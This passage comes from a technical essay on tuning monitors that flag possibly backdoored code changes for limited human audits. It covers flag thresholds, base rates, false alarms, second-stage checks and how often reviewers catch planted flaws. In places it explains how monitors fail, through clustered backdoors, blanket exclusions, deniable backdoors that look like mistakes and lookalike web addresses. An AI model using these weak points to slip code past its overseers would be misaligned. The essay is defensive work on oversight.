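The threshold can also move as changes arrive. One simple rule raises it after every flag and lowers it by a much smaller amount after every change that passes:

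new threshold = old threshold + η × (flag − r)

Here flag is 1 if the monitor flagged the latest change and 0 if it did not, r is the target rate and η is the step size. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, r is 0.5% and η is 0.05. Each flag then raises the threshold by about 0.05, and each unflagged change lowers it by 0.00025. The steps cancel out when the monitor flags one change in 200, which is the target. Adding up all the steps gives

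number of flags = r × number of changes + (final threshold − first threshold) / η

If the threshold rises above 1, the monitor flags nothing and the threshold comes back down. If it falls to 0, the monitor flags everything and the threshold goes back up. The last term therefore stays between −21 and 21, whatever scores the monitor gives. Over a year of 520,000 changes, the team would get 2,600 flags, give or take 21.

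This guarantee covers only the number of flags. If several backdoors arrive close together, the flags on the first few raise the threshold for the others. If the suspicion scores of honest code slowly rise, the threshold rises too, and the detection rate falls while the number of flags stays on target. The team would notice this drop only if it also measured detection, for instance with seeded backdoors.

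### Reading a threshold off honest scores

A team that wants a fixed threshold can take it from a ranked list of honest scores. Suppose the calibration set contains n honest changes and the monitor flags any new change that scores above the j-th highest of them. If a new honest change is of the same kind as those in the set, and no scores tie, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The monitor flags it only if it takes one of the top j places, so the expected false-positive rate is

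j / (n + 1)

For a rate of 0.5%, the team could use the 10th-highest of 1,999 scores as the threshold, because 10/2,000 is 0.5%. The highest of 199 scores gives the same expected rate, and with fewer than 199 the rule can't get the rate as low as 0.5%. The 0.001% rate for PyPI would require at least 99,999 honest releases, about five weeks of uploads in 2022.

The formula gives the false-positive rate averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, and a small set can produce a rate far from that average. With 199 scores, the threshold depends entirely on one unusual change. If all 199 scores fall outside the top 1% of honest scores, the true false-positive rate will be above 1%. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 13.5%, and the invented organisation would then get more than 100 false alarms a week, on average, until it recalibrated. The standard deviation due to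 the choice of calibration set is about 16 false alarms a week with 1,999 scores, and about 7 with the 50th-highest of 9,999 scores.

Ties make the rule stricter, because it doesn't flag a change whose score only equals the j-th score. A few undetected backdoors in the calibration set also make it slightly stricter. If two backdoors were among the top 50 of those 9,999 scores, the expected rate would fall from 0.50% to 0.48%.

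A much bigger problem arises when the code in daily use differs from the calibration set. A team may start using a new programming language or merge larger changes than before. The calibration set may also include code that the monitor was trained on, which it will probably score too low. An updated model or a reworded instruction changes the scores even if the code stays the same.

In scanner tests by Vu and colleagues, PyPI's own checks, limited to the installation script, flagged 14.9% of the randomly chosen packages and 33.2% of the popular ones. Both groups were almost certainly benign. A team that calibrated on random packages and then monitored popular ones would have had more than twice as many false alarms as it expected.

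### One detector with two budgets

Montaruli and colleagues designed their package classifier for organisations with different budgets. They ran a later version on 91,949 releases uploaded to PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. They also ran it on 1,596 releases of 584 packages that a large software company uses, with a target of 10% because the company could check a larger share of those releases.

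The table shows the results at these and other settings, with the realised false-positive rates in brackets.

| Target false-positive rate | Malicious PyPI releases caught, of 216 | False alarms on PyPI | False alarms at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 (96%) | 27,478 (30.0%) | 130 (8.1%) |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 (9.99%) | 46 (2.9%) |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 (0.85%) | 2 (0.13%) |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 (0.088%) | 0 |

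At the 0.1% target, the detector raised 2.18 false alarms a day on PyPI. The study compares this with the budget of 20 minutes a week from the 2022 interviews. At one minute each, the false alarms take about 15 minutes a week, which is within the budget. However, administrators want to look at every package before they remove it, so the 2.48 malicious releases a day need audits too, which brings the total to about 33 minutes a week. A target of 0.05% would reduce the total to about 21 minutes, and the detector would catch 77 of the 216 malicious releases, or 36%.

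The actual rates on PyPI are all at or below their targets. The study doesn't explain the shortfalls, but it labels the targets as maximums, and tied scores would produce such gaps. Several releases of one package can have almost identical features and get the same score, so a slightly lower threshold might have added over a hundred false alarms and pushed the rate past 1%. The near-perfect match at 10% and 30% suggests that the researchers chose those two thresholds after scoring the same releases. A team that has to choose its threshold in advance will probably see larger errors.

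The company's results are such a case, because its thresholds came from the PyPI releases. At a 10% target, the team should have expected about 160 false alarms over the 37 days, but it got 46, or 1.24 a day. The most likely reason is that a company's dependencies are mostly established packages, while PyPI also has many small and hastily made ones. The benign examples that the researchers added to the training data also came from packages with above-average ratings for popularity and maintenance, and probably included earlier releases of some of the company's packages.

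Here established packages raised fewer false alarms than PyPI as a whole, while in the 2022 tests popular packages raised more. The scanners in those tests counted matches to a list of patterns, and popular packages contain far more code to match. A team therefore can't tell from the kind of code alone whether it will raise more or fewer false alarms.

The company had fewer false alarms than planned, but it was also aiming for the 91% detection rate that goes with the 10% setting on PyPI. Its real detection rate is unknown because nobody attacked any of its packages during the study. Most malware on PyPI comes in newly created packages, but for a company that depends on established ones, the greater threat is attacks like those on LiteLLM and telnyx, which add malicious code to a widely used package. If the surrounding benign code lowers the score of a malicious release as well, the detection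 rate could be well below 91%. The company could correct the false-positive rate by calibrating on its own past releases. The PyPI threshold for 30% would already have used most of its audit budget, with 130 false alarms, or 3.5 a day.

### Audits of unequal length

Checking a one-line fix takes far less time than checking a merge that touches seventy files, so the budget is better expressed in minutes than in audits of equal length. The number of audits it covers depends on the average time for a flagged change, which may be longer than the average for all changes because a monitor that splits changes tends to rank large ones higher. If flagged changes take 20 minutes each instead of 12, the invented organisation's 600 minutes cover only 30 audits, and the flag rate must fall from 0.5% to 0.3%.

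Some audits are also much shorter than others because the auditor has seen the code before. The malicious releases that Montaruli and colleagues found at the 0.1% setting belonged to only 22 campaigns, and the malicious code within each campaign was identical or nearly identical. After checking one release, an auditor can finish checking the others in its campaign almost immediately.

When audits differ in length, working down the list of scores no longer makes the best use of the time. The team should rank changes by the harm it expects to prevent per minute:

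priority = probability of a backdoor × harm if missed × chance that the audit catches it / minutes needed

Suppose one large change has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor and takes an hour to audit, while each of ten small changes has a 0.5% chance and takes six minutes. If the other factors are equal, an hour spent on the small changes finds 0.05 backdoors on average, compared with 0.02 for the large one. The small changes should come first, although each has a lower score. But if the large change affects the login system of a widely used product, and a backdoor there would do five times as much harm, the large change should come first.

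This method requires more from the scores than a correct order. If one change is half as likely as another to contain a backdoor but takes a third of the time to audit, the team should audit it first. The team therefore needs to know how many times more likely one change is to contain a backdoor than another, though it still doesn't need the true probabilities.

Researchers who predict accidental bugs call this approach effort-aware defect prediction. They often report recall at 20% of effort, which is the share of buggy changes a reviewer would find by following the ranking until they had read 20% of all changed lines. This measure is far too generous for a backdoor monitor. Auditing every change would take the invented organisation 2,000 hours a week, so 20% would take 400 hours, forty times its budget. The monitor catches more than 94% of backdoors at 20% of effort, but 43% at the 0.5%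 that the organisation's budget covers. A useful test would report recall at the share of effort the team actually has available.

Dividing by audit time also pushes large changes down the list, and in a busy week the team might not read any of them. The team could reserve some hours for large changes, or shorten those audits by pointing the auditor to the right lines, as Lily does. If that cut the one-hour audit in the example to ten minutes, the large change would move ahead of the small ones.

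## Why honest code raises so many alarms

Honest changes fill most of an auditor's queue mainly because there are so many of them. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that detects computer break-ins, and the same arithmetic applies to checking code for backdoors.

Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

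### Bayes' rule on 10,000 changes

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged change contains a backdoor, which is the monitor's precision:

precision = b × detection rate / [b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate]

The invented organisation with 50 audits a week receives 10,000 changes a week, two of them backdoored. Its monitor has a detection rate of 43% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so on average it flags 0.86 backdoored changes and 50 honest ones a week. Precision is about 0.86/51, or 1.7%, which means auditors examine about 59 changes for every one that is backdoored.

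The flag is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.43/0.005, or 86. But the odds were only 1 to 4,999 beforehand, so they rise to about 1 to 58.

For half of the flagged changes to be backdoored, the monitor could flag only 0.86 honest changes a week, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. Raising the threshold would not achieve this, because it would also lower the detection rate. At the strictest setting in the earlier table, the monitor flags 10 honest changes and 0.26 backdoored ones a week, and precision is still only 2.5%. Catching more backdoors wouldn't help much either. A monitor that always caught both of the week's backdoored changes, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, would have a precision of 3.8%.

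Axelsson reached the same conclusion about break-ins. He imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions, so one record in 50,000 comes from an intruder. If the detector wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, precision is 66% with perfect detection and 58% with a detection rate of 70%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited the argument and found that people in the field still had no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

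The audits are still worthwhile at a precision of 1.7%. The invented organisation spends under 12 hours auditing for each backdoored change that reaches an auditor. At the costs assumed earlier, an audit justifies its cost if the chance of a backdoor is above 1 in 2,000, and here it is 1 in 59. But this calculation assumes that the auditor examines the fifty-ninth change as carefully as the first.

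The effect appears in real code. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models that predict which commits introduce vulnerabilities. One of its measures is roughly the average precision over all detection rates. On FFmpeg, a video-processing library, this measure averaged 0.833 across the models when about half of the test commits were vulnerable, and 0.076 for the same models on all commits. On the Linux kernel, it fell from 0.805 to 0.017.

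The rarity of vulnerable commits, which the researchers blame, can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate and it also fell, from 0.884 to 0.676 on FFmpeg and from 0.853 to 0.681 on Linux. The balanced test used only vulnerability fixes as its safe examples, and ordinary commits were evidently harder to tell apart from vulnerable ones than those fixes were.

### Harmless code that looks malicious

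A monitor that flags 0.5% of honest changes will pick the ones that look most like attacks. Many of these changes call the same functions as malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* gives the example of gen_wrappers, an honest image-processing package. Three leading scanners flagged it because its function calls resemble those of gmgeoip, a malicious package that sends information about the user's computer to a remote server.

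Install scripts, which run automatically when someone installs a package, cause the same difficulty. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) found that 72% of 6,420 malicious npm packages abused them. Honest packages use them too, so one scanner that flagged every install script raised 6,243 false alarms. Another, which required stronger evidence, caught less than 15% of the abuse.

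Lamb and colleagues point out that a legitimate change to the permissions of a namespace, a separate area within a shared computer system, can be impossible to distinguish from abuse. The honest and malicious edits can be identical, so the auditor has to find out whether someone had a good reason to request the change, and the code may not show that.

Test fixtures are files that exist only for a program's tests to use. They may contain fake passwords, deliberately broken files or encoded data, all of which look suspicious out of context. Demos often download something and run it in a few lines, without the surrounding code that would explain why. Large merges contain more code that could set off an alarm, and four of them caused most of Lily's false alarms on commits.

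Demos also caused 25 of MalGuard's 31 false alarms among 64,348 new PyPI packages. *MalGuard* describes the other six as pranks, such as crazy-thursday, which displays "Crazy Thursday" messages on the user's computer and does no harm. Of the 144 flagged packages, 113 were confirmed as malicious, a precision of 78%.

This precision is high partly because malware is fairly common on PyPI. If the reviewers found all the malicious packages, the base rate was about 0.18% and the false-positive rate was 31/64,235, or about 0.05%. In the invented organisation, where the base rate is 0.02%, the same false-positive rate would give a precision of at most 29%.

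### Honest flaws that score as high as backdoors

Some honest code raises an alarm because it is dangerous. Suppose 2% of honest changes contain an accidental flaw that is as exploitable as a backdoor, and the monitor scores changes only by how exploitable they are. Each week, 200 honest changes then tie with the two backdoored ones at the top of the list. With 50 audits for these 202 changes, each backdoor has about a one in four chance of being audited.

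This monitor already finds every flaw, so making it better at finding flaws wouldn't help. The organisation could spend 40 hours a week auditing all 202 changes, or it could look for evidence of intent to tell the backdoors from the mistakes. The monitor with a 43% detection rate does better with the same 50 audits, so it must either use some evidence besides exploitability or be scoring code with fewer accidental flaws.

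The limit depends heavily on how common such flaws are. Nguyen and colleagues traced known vulnerabilities back to the commits that introduced them, mostly in code written before AI assistants were common. They found 5,101 such commits among 88,178 in FFmpeg (5.8%) and 4,614 among 993,704 in Linux (0.46%). The table applies these shares to the invented organisation.

| Honest changes with a flaw that ties with a backdoor | Number a week | Share of backdoors that 50 audits reach |
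|---|---|---|
| 0.46% (the Linux share) | 46 | 100% |
| 2% | 200 | 25% |
| 5.8% (the FFmpeg share) | 580 | 9% |

The 13-fold difference between FFmpeg and Linux is probably due at least partly to how the researchers counted flaws. For Linux, they counted only commits that a later fix named as the cause, while for FFmpeg they used an algorithm to trace fixed lines back to their origin. Both counts leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, but many known vulnerabilities are minor or hard to exploit and wouldn't score as high as a backdoor.

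Evidence on AI-written code is mixed. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses logs of real programming sessions that developers agreed to share. The researchers ran Semgrep, a scanner that matches code against patterns, before and after each commit. They counted 0.12 new security findings per 1,000 added lines in commits written only by people, 0.15 in those written by people and an AI agent together, and 0.47 in "vibe-coded" commits, where the agent wrote nearly everything.

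At those rates, about 1.2% of 100-line changes by people and 4.7% of vibe-coded ones would contain a new finding, if findings rarely occur together. If every finding received the same suspicion score as a backdoor, 50 audits would reach 41% of the backdoors in an organisation where people wrote all the code and 11% in one where agents did. The comparison is imperfect because a Semgrep finding isn't a confirmed vulnerability, and developers may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

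Shares for whole files or pull requests are higher. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found an identifiable vulnerability in 12.1% of 7,703 public files that developers credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 104 of 675 such pull requests (15.4%) introduced at least one Semgrep finding. The most common type was an inefficient text-matching pattern that can slow or stall a program. A good monitor should score this flaw well below a backdoor. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found more vulnerabilities in AI-written Python than in human-written Python but almost the same range of types, which suggests that the models repeat a few mistakes often.

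Other studies found little or no difference. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI agents' pull requests that attracted no discussion and found that 93 to 100% of them, depending on the agent, left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared commits by three agents with human commits. Bug fixes followed the agents' commits less often than chance would predict. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but reverted OpenHands' commits 34% more often. The figures for fixes and reversals cover bugs of all kinds, and a security flaw can go unnoticed and unfixed for years.

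Tests that target known weak spots give much worse results. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, removed code from projects with known vulnerabilities and asked six leading AI agents to rewrite it. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, the new code worked in 73.6 to 91.3% of tasks, but it both worked and resisted the attack in at most 25.1%. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a similar test with 186 tasks, agents solved more than half of them but failed over 70% of the security tests.

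Neither test shows how often agents introduce vulnerabilities in ordinary changes, because both used places where a vulnerability had already occurred. Wu and colleagues also favoured the hardest cases. The tests do show that when nobody mentions security, current agents often repeat earlier developers' mistakes.

An assumption of 2% is therefore plausible for both human-written and AI-written code, but the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The limit depends on how many accidental flaws would score as high as a backdoor, and no study in this group measured that.

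### Whether an accidental flaw is a false alarm

When a backdoor monitor flags an accidental flaw, the flag is a false positive because nobody planted the flaw. A security reviewer would still call it a useful find. In the 2% example, a week's 50 audits find an average of 0.5 backdoors and 49.5 accidental flaws. Precision is 1% if only backdoors count and 100% if any exploitable flaw counts.

The best argument for counting every exploitable flaw is that attackers can use the accidental ones too. Counting them all also helps with deniable backdoors, which look exactly like mistakes, because an auditor can close the backdoor by having the flaw fixed as a mistake, without having to prove intent.

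However, besides fixing a backdoor, the organisation has to find out who planted it, remove that person's access and check their other changes. If the auditor treats it as an accidental bug, the same person can try again. Also, if every flaw counts as a correct detection, a monitor that gave high scores to accidental flaws and low scores to backdoors could have a precision of 100% and still be useless against backdoors.

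Some cases are hard to classify as either true or false positives. MalGuard's researchers counted the six pranks as false positives but reported them to PyPI anyway. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, lists penetration tests among the activity that Datadog's monitor has helped to identify. These are authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, so the monitor has found attack code that was not meant to do harm.

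A team can keep both counts if its auditors record whether each flagged change contained a backdoor, an accidental flaw worth fixing, or nothing wrong. The auditors can then pass the accidental flaws to the people who fix ordinary bugs. Audits that find only accidental flaws still use up the budget for finding backdoors, so an organisation that values finding those flaws has a reason to pay for more audits.

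### How Datadog reduced its false alarms

Datadog's pull-request monitor began as an internal one-day experiment. Lamb and colleagues brought its false-positive rate down from over 10% to a reported 0.03%. They started by collecting examples, because no public collection of malicious pull requests existed. Over several months, they labelled real attacks, simulated attacks written by people and language models, and honest pull requests from the company's own projects. The honest examples included large rewrites and changes that looked risky but were safe. They update the collection every week and add new false alarms to it.

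Lamb and colleagues also added descriptions of known false alarms to the model's instructions and excluded patterns they considered safe, such as demo environments and tests of TLS, the standard method of encrypting web traffic. They made further adjustments after the trial in which security staff checked every alert. Colleagues who specialise in simulated attacks also tried to fool the monitor. Lamb and colleagues say most of the improvement came from better instructions and data, and little from switching to newer models.

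The figures are Datadog's own, and the company sells the monitor. Lamb and colleagues don't describe a test set that wasn't used for the adjustments. A monitor whose instructions list its past mistakes will probably do better on those cases than on unfamiliar code, so another organisation that adopted it should expect more false alarms at first.

Exclusions also leave code unchecked, and the false-positive rate doesn't measure the attacks missed there. Ignoring test demos would have removed 25 of MalGuard's 31 false alarms and raised its precision from 78% to 95%, provided that none of the malicious packages would have been mistaken for a demo. A monitor that ignored test data would have skipped most of the malicious code in the XZ Utils attack.

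Narrow exclusions are safer than broad ones. If a team exempts a file only while its content exactly matches what an auditor approved, any edit puts it back under review. Exempting a whole folder also exempts whatever someone puts there later. The team can audit a few randomly chosen excluded changes each week, or lower the scores of a suspect category instead of removing it from the list.

### Comparison with the old version and proof by test

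A monitor can also ignore whatever was in the program before a change. Lily ignores existing behaviour, and Doutre and colleagues ignore existing code. When a new version of a package arrives, Datadog's monitor can limit its check to what has changed since the previous version. Odd but harmless code then raises an alarm at most once, rather than at every release.

Comparing a new version of a package with the old one treats the old version as safe. If the old version already contains a backdoor, the monitor will not flag that code. The comparison also can't help with new packages, which have no old version and account for most of the malware on PyPI.

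A stricter approach is to send a flag to an auditor only after the monitor has proved it by producing an input that makes the program do something it should never do. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) notes that a failed security test guarantees that there is a vulnerability, but no set of tests can cover every malicious input. Passing the tests therefore doesn't prove that code is safe.

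A security test of this kind has to run the program. Security experts who checked the existing tests for Wu and colleagues' benchmark found that many inspected only the source code's text, and in some cases adding particular comments was enough to pass. The experts rewrote these tests as attacks on the running program, and accepted a new test only if the vulnerable version failed it and the repaired version passed.

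Requiring a failed test would remove many harmless oddities from the queue, such as demos and fake passwords. Accidental flaws would stay, because an exploitable bug also fails the test, so the benign-bug limit would remain. The requirement would also discard any backdoor that the tester can't trigger, such as one whose trigger requires a key that only the attacker has. A failed test is a good reason to move a change to the top of the queue, but requiring one before an audit would be risky.

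### Adding a second stage

A second reviewer can check the flagged changes before they reach the auditors, so the first monitor can use a much lower threshold. In the invented organisation, the first stage detects 89% of backdoored changes at a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose the second stage passes on 90% of the backdoored changes it receives and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Honest changes a week | Backdoored changes a week (average) |
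|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 9,998 | 2 |
| After the first stage | 500 | 1.78 |
| After the second stage | 50 | 1.60 |

The auditors still receive about 50 changes a week, but these now include 80% of the backdoors, up from 43% with the first monitor alone. Precision rises only from 1.7% to 3.1%, so nearly all the flagged changes are still honest. The second stage checks about 500 changes a week. At 12 minutes each, this would take a person 100 hours, so most organisations would need to automate it.

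The calculation assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently. If the second stage flags 10% of all honest changes but ranks changes in exactly the same order as the first, its top 10% includes all of the first stage's top 5%, so it removes none of the 500 false alarms. To get back to 50 audits, the team would have to raise the threshold until the detection rate was 43% again. Shared errors matter less for backdoored changes. With detection rates of 89% and 90%, both stages must flag between 79% and 89% of backdoors, however closely they agree.

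Two different language models don't necessarily make independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would have given 33%. Errors were more alike among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies. These were general-knowledge questions, so the figures don't carry over directly to code. A team can avoid assuming independence by measuring the second stage's error rates on changes that the first stage has flagged.

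Giving the second stage different evidence should make it less likely to repeat the first stage's errors. In the later version of Datadog's monitor, a cheap model reads only the changed code and flags anything suspicious. A more capable model then investigates the flagged changes with tools that let it read other files, look for suspicious commits that the author later reversed, and check the author's history. In one real attack, it found that the author's account was only seven days old.

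Doutre and colleagues tested both versions on 690 code changes, and the second stage reduced false positives from 17 to 0. This test, again the vendor's own, is too small to show how rare false alarms are in daily use. The second stage is also affordable because few items reach it. For a package of median size, Datadog estimates $0.016 for the first stage and $0.17 for the second. If 5% of packages need both, the average cost is about $0.025.

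The second stage can't catch a backdoor that the first has cleared, so Datadog's engineers had to make the cheap first-stage model flag changes more readily. Even then, it accepted web addresses that looked much like Datadog's own, because it had no way to look them up. The engineers fixed this with a simple program that compares every address in a change with a list of likely imitations and passes the result to the model.

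## What human audits cost and what auditors catch

However many automated stages come first, the last one is a person, and people miss backdoors too. An audit is a second detector with its own detection rate and false-positive rate. The process stops a backdoor only if the monitor flags it and the auditor then recognises it, so

share of backdoors stopped = monitor's detection rate × auditor's detection rate

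In the invented organisation, the first monitor on its own flags 43% of the backdoored changes. If auditors recognise 70% of those, the organisation stops 30% of all backdoored changes (43% × 70%). Of the two backdoored changes that arrive in an average week, auditors stop 0.60, miss 0.26, and never see the other 1.14.

The 70% has to be the rate at which auditors recognise flagged backdoors, which may differ from their rate on all backdoors. A monitor probably flags the more obvious backdoors, which are also easier for a person to recognise.

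Auditors can also reject honest code. If they mistook 2% of the 50 honest changes in the week's queue for backdoors, they would block one honest change a week, more than the 0.60 backdoors they stop.

More time per audit should help auditors catch more, but ten hours a week then covers fewer audits. The table shows how good auditors would have to be at each audit length to stop the same 30% of backdoors.

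| Minutes per audit | Audits a week | Backdoors the monitor flags | Auditors' detection rate needed to stop 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 12 | 50 | 43% | 70% |
| 24 | 25 | 27% | impossible |

Doubling the length of each audit would be a mistake here even if it made the auditors perfect, because the monitor would then flag only 27% of the backdoors. Halving the length would help if the auditors still recognised more than half of the backdoors they saw.

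### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

The closest evidence on auditors comes from experiments in which researchers plant an ordinary vulnerability and count how many reviewers report it. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines. The instructions did not mention security. One version of the change allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field, and 52 of its 80 reviewers (65%) reported the flaw. The other version accepted negative numbers where only positive ones made sense, which users could exploit for their own benefit. Both flaws come from not checking the input, but only 14 of the 66 people who reviewed the second version (21%) reported the problem.

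The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another seven found the negative-number flaw, which brought the totals to 81% and 32%. The remaining 60 people never found the vulnerability in their code. Most of the improvement probably came from the warning rather than the second look alone, because the code also contained an ordinary bug that about half the participants had missed, and nobody found it the second time.

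Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) later tested the effect of such instructions directly in *Less is More*. They asked 150 people to review a code change with two vulnerabilities. The change revealed sensitive data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions to the reviewers | Reviewers | Found the data leak | Found the use of MD5 |
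|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The checklists made no significant difference, even when every item on them was relevant to the change. Participants decided when to end their reviews, and those who took longer were more likely to find the data leak. Those who reported interruptions were less likely to find it.

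The last three rows are the relevant ones, because auditors know that they are looking for something malicious. The assumed detection rate of 70% is slightly above the best of these rows. Professional auditors may do better than these volunteers, who earned a $5 donation to charity for taking part. But the code was short, and detection would be much worse for some of the hardest flaws. If auditors recognised only 32% of flagged backdoors, as the volunteers did with the negative numbers after the warning, the invented organisation would stop 14% of all backdoors.

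In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This suggests that each auditor also has a threshold for raising an alarm, and that auditors' results differ partly because their thresholds do.

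Long reviews can also miss bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid reviewers examined short pieces of code, mostly Python, into which other reviewers had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, including writing up their findings, but caught substantially fewer of the bugs than two language models did. The people who inserted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a model would sometimes miss, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

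Given those 50 minutes, 12 minutes per audit may also be optimistic, although PyPI's administrators needed only about one minute to check an alert. If each audit took 50 minutes, the invented organisation could do 12 a week. The monitor would then flag about 15% of the backdoors, and auditors who detect 70% of those flagged would stop 11% of all backdoors.

None of these experiments used a backdoor with an explicit trigger and payload. Code that opens a root shell for anyone with a smiley in their user name is much easier to recognise as wrong than a missing check on a number. The results are therefore most informative about deniable backdoors.

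### Looking for something rare

Every participant's code in the experiments by Braz and colleagues contained a vulnerability, whereas only one in 59 changes in the invented organisation's queue contains a backdoor. There is good reason to think this rarity makes auditors worse at finding backdoors.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments found the same effect among airport baggage screeners and radiologists. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, so their false alarms fall as their misses rise.

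The direction of the effect probably carries over to code, but the size may not. Searching an image takes seconds, and the viewer can move on as soon as nothing stands out. An audit takes minutes, the monitor may have flagged particular lines, and a team can require a written reason for accepting a change. However, many real organisations will have far fewer backdoors than the invented one. An auditor who has worked for years without seeing a real backdoor has good reason to expect the next change to be harmless too. Seeding backdoors would at least give auditors some to find.

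A related problem is alert fatigue, in which people who deal with many false alarms start to take each new one less seriously. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi et al., 2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's systems for attacks. They said their tools raised a great many false alarms, and they attributed most alarms to legitimate activity. Because the study collected opinions, it can't show how many attacks the analysts missed as a result.

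Developers who use vulnerability detectors have similar complaints. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Steenhoek and colleagues observed 17 professional developers using an AI detector on production code. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems. An auditor's queue contains an even smaller share of real finds, so auditors could become fatigued. But 50 audits a week is manageable, and auditors can't switch off the queue as easily as developers can switch off a plug-in.

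Doubling both flags and audit hours is unlikely to reduce the number of backdoors the invented organisation stops. The monitor's detection rate would rise from 43% to 60%, and precision would fall from 1.7% to 1.2%. The organisation would stop fewer backdoors only if the auditors' detection rate dropped from 70% to below 50%. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the miss rate rose by 23 percentage points when targets went from one in two images to one in a hundred. A fall in precision from 1.7% to 1.2% is unlikely to have anything like that effect.

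The danger is greater if the monitor flags more changes but the auditors get no more time. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the monitor would flag 94% of the backdoors, but the auditors would have to check about 1,000 changes in ten hours, or 36 seconds each. To match the original result, they would need to recognise 32% of the backdoors at that speed. They almost certainly would not manage that for anything subtler than an obvious root shell.

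### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI faced the same trade-off when it built an automated reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that reads every pull request at the company and comments on the problems it finds. It looks for bugs in general, not planted backdoors, and they report no tests on backdoors. The comments go to the author of the change, who already knows the code, rather than to a separate auditor.

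The engineers chose precision over recall, accepting that the reviewer would miss some more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. For the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training models to write code, the engineers accept more false alarms to catch more bugs. Users can also shift the balance with an instruction, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible.

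When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review helped further. The engineers measured this by asking people to rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge whether a comment was correct when they hadn't written the code. The ratings are therefore uncertain, and auditors reviewing other people's code will have the same difficulty.

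OpenAI also released the reviewer to the public, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The author changed the code after 46% of those comments and after 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code. The two percentages are weak evidence for this. An author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, and people may care less about changes they didn't write. More importantly, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. If it has a blind spot, it will make a mistake and then fail to comment on it, and neither percentage will show this.

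In a more direct comparison, the engineers gave the reviewer a set of problems that people had already confirmed and varied how much computation it could use. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. However, as the engineers cut the computation, the share it found dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test also left out problems that people had missed, which matter most for backdoors.

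A monitor that flagged 36% of changes would be useless to the hypothetical organisation, which would get 3,600 flags a week but could audit only 50. OpenAI can handle so many comments because ordinary bugs are common and the author of each change checks the comments on it.

### When a flag is worth an audit

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment:

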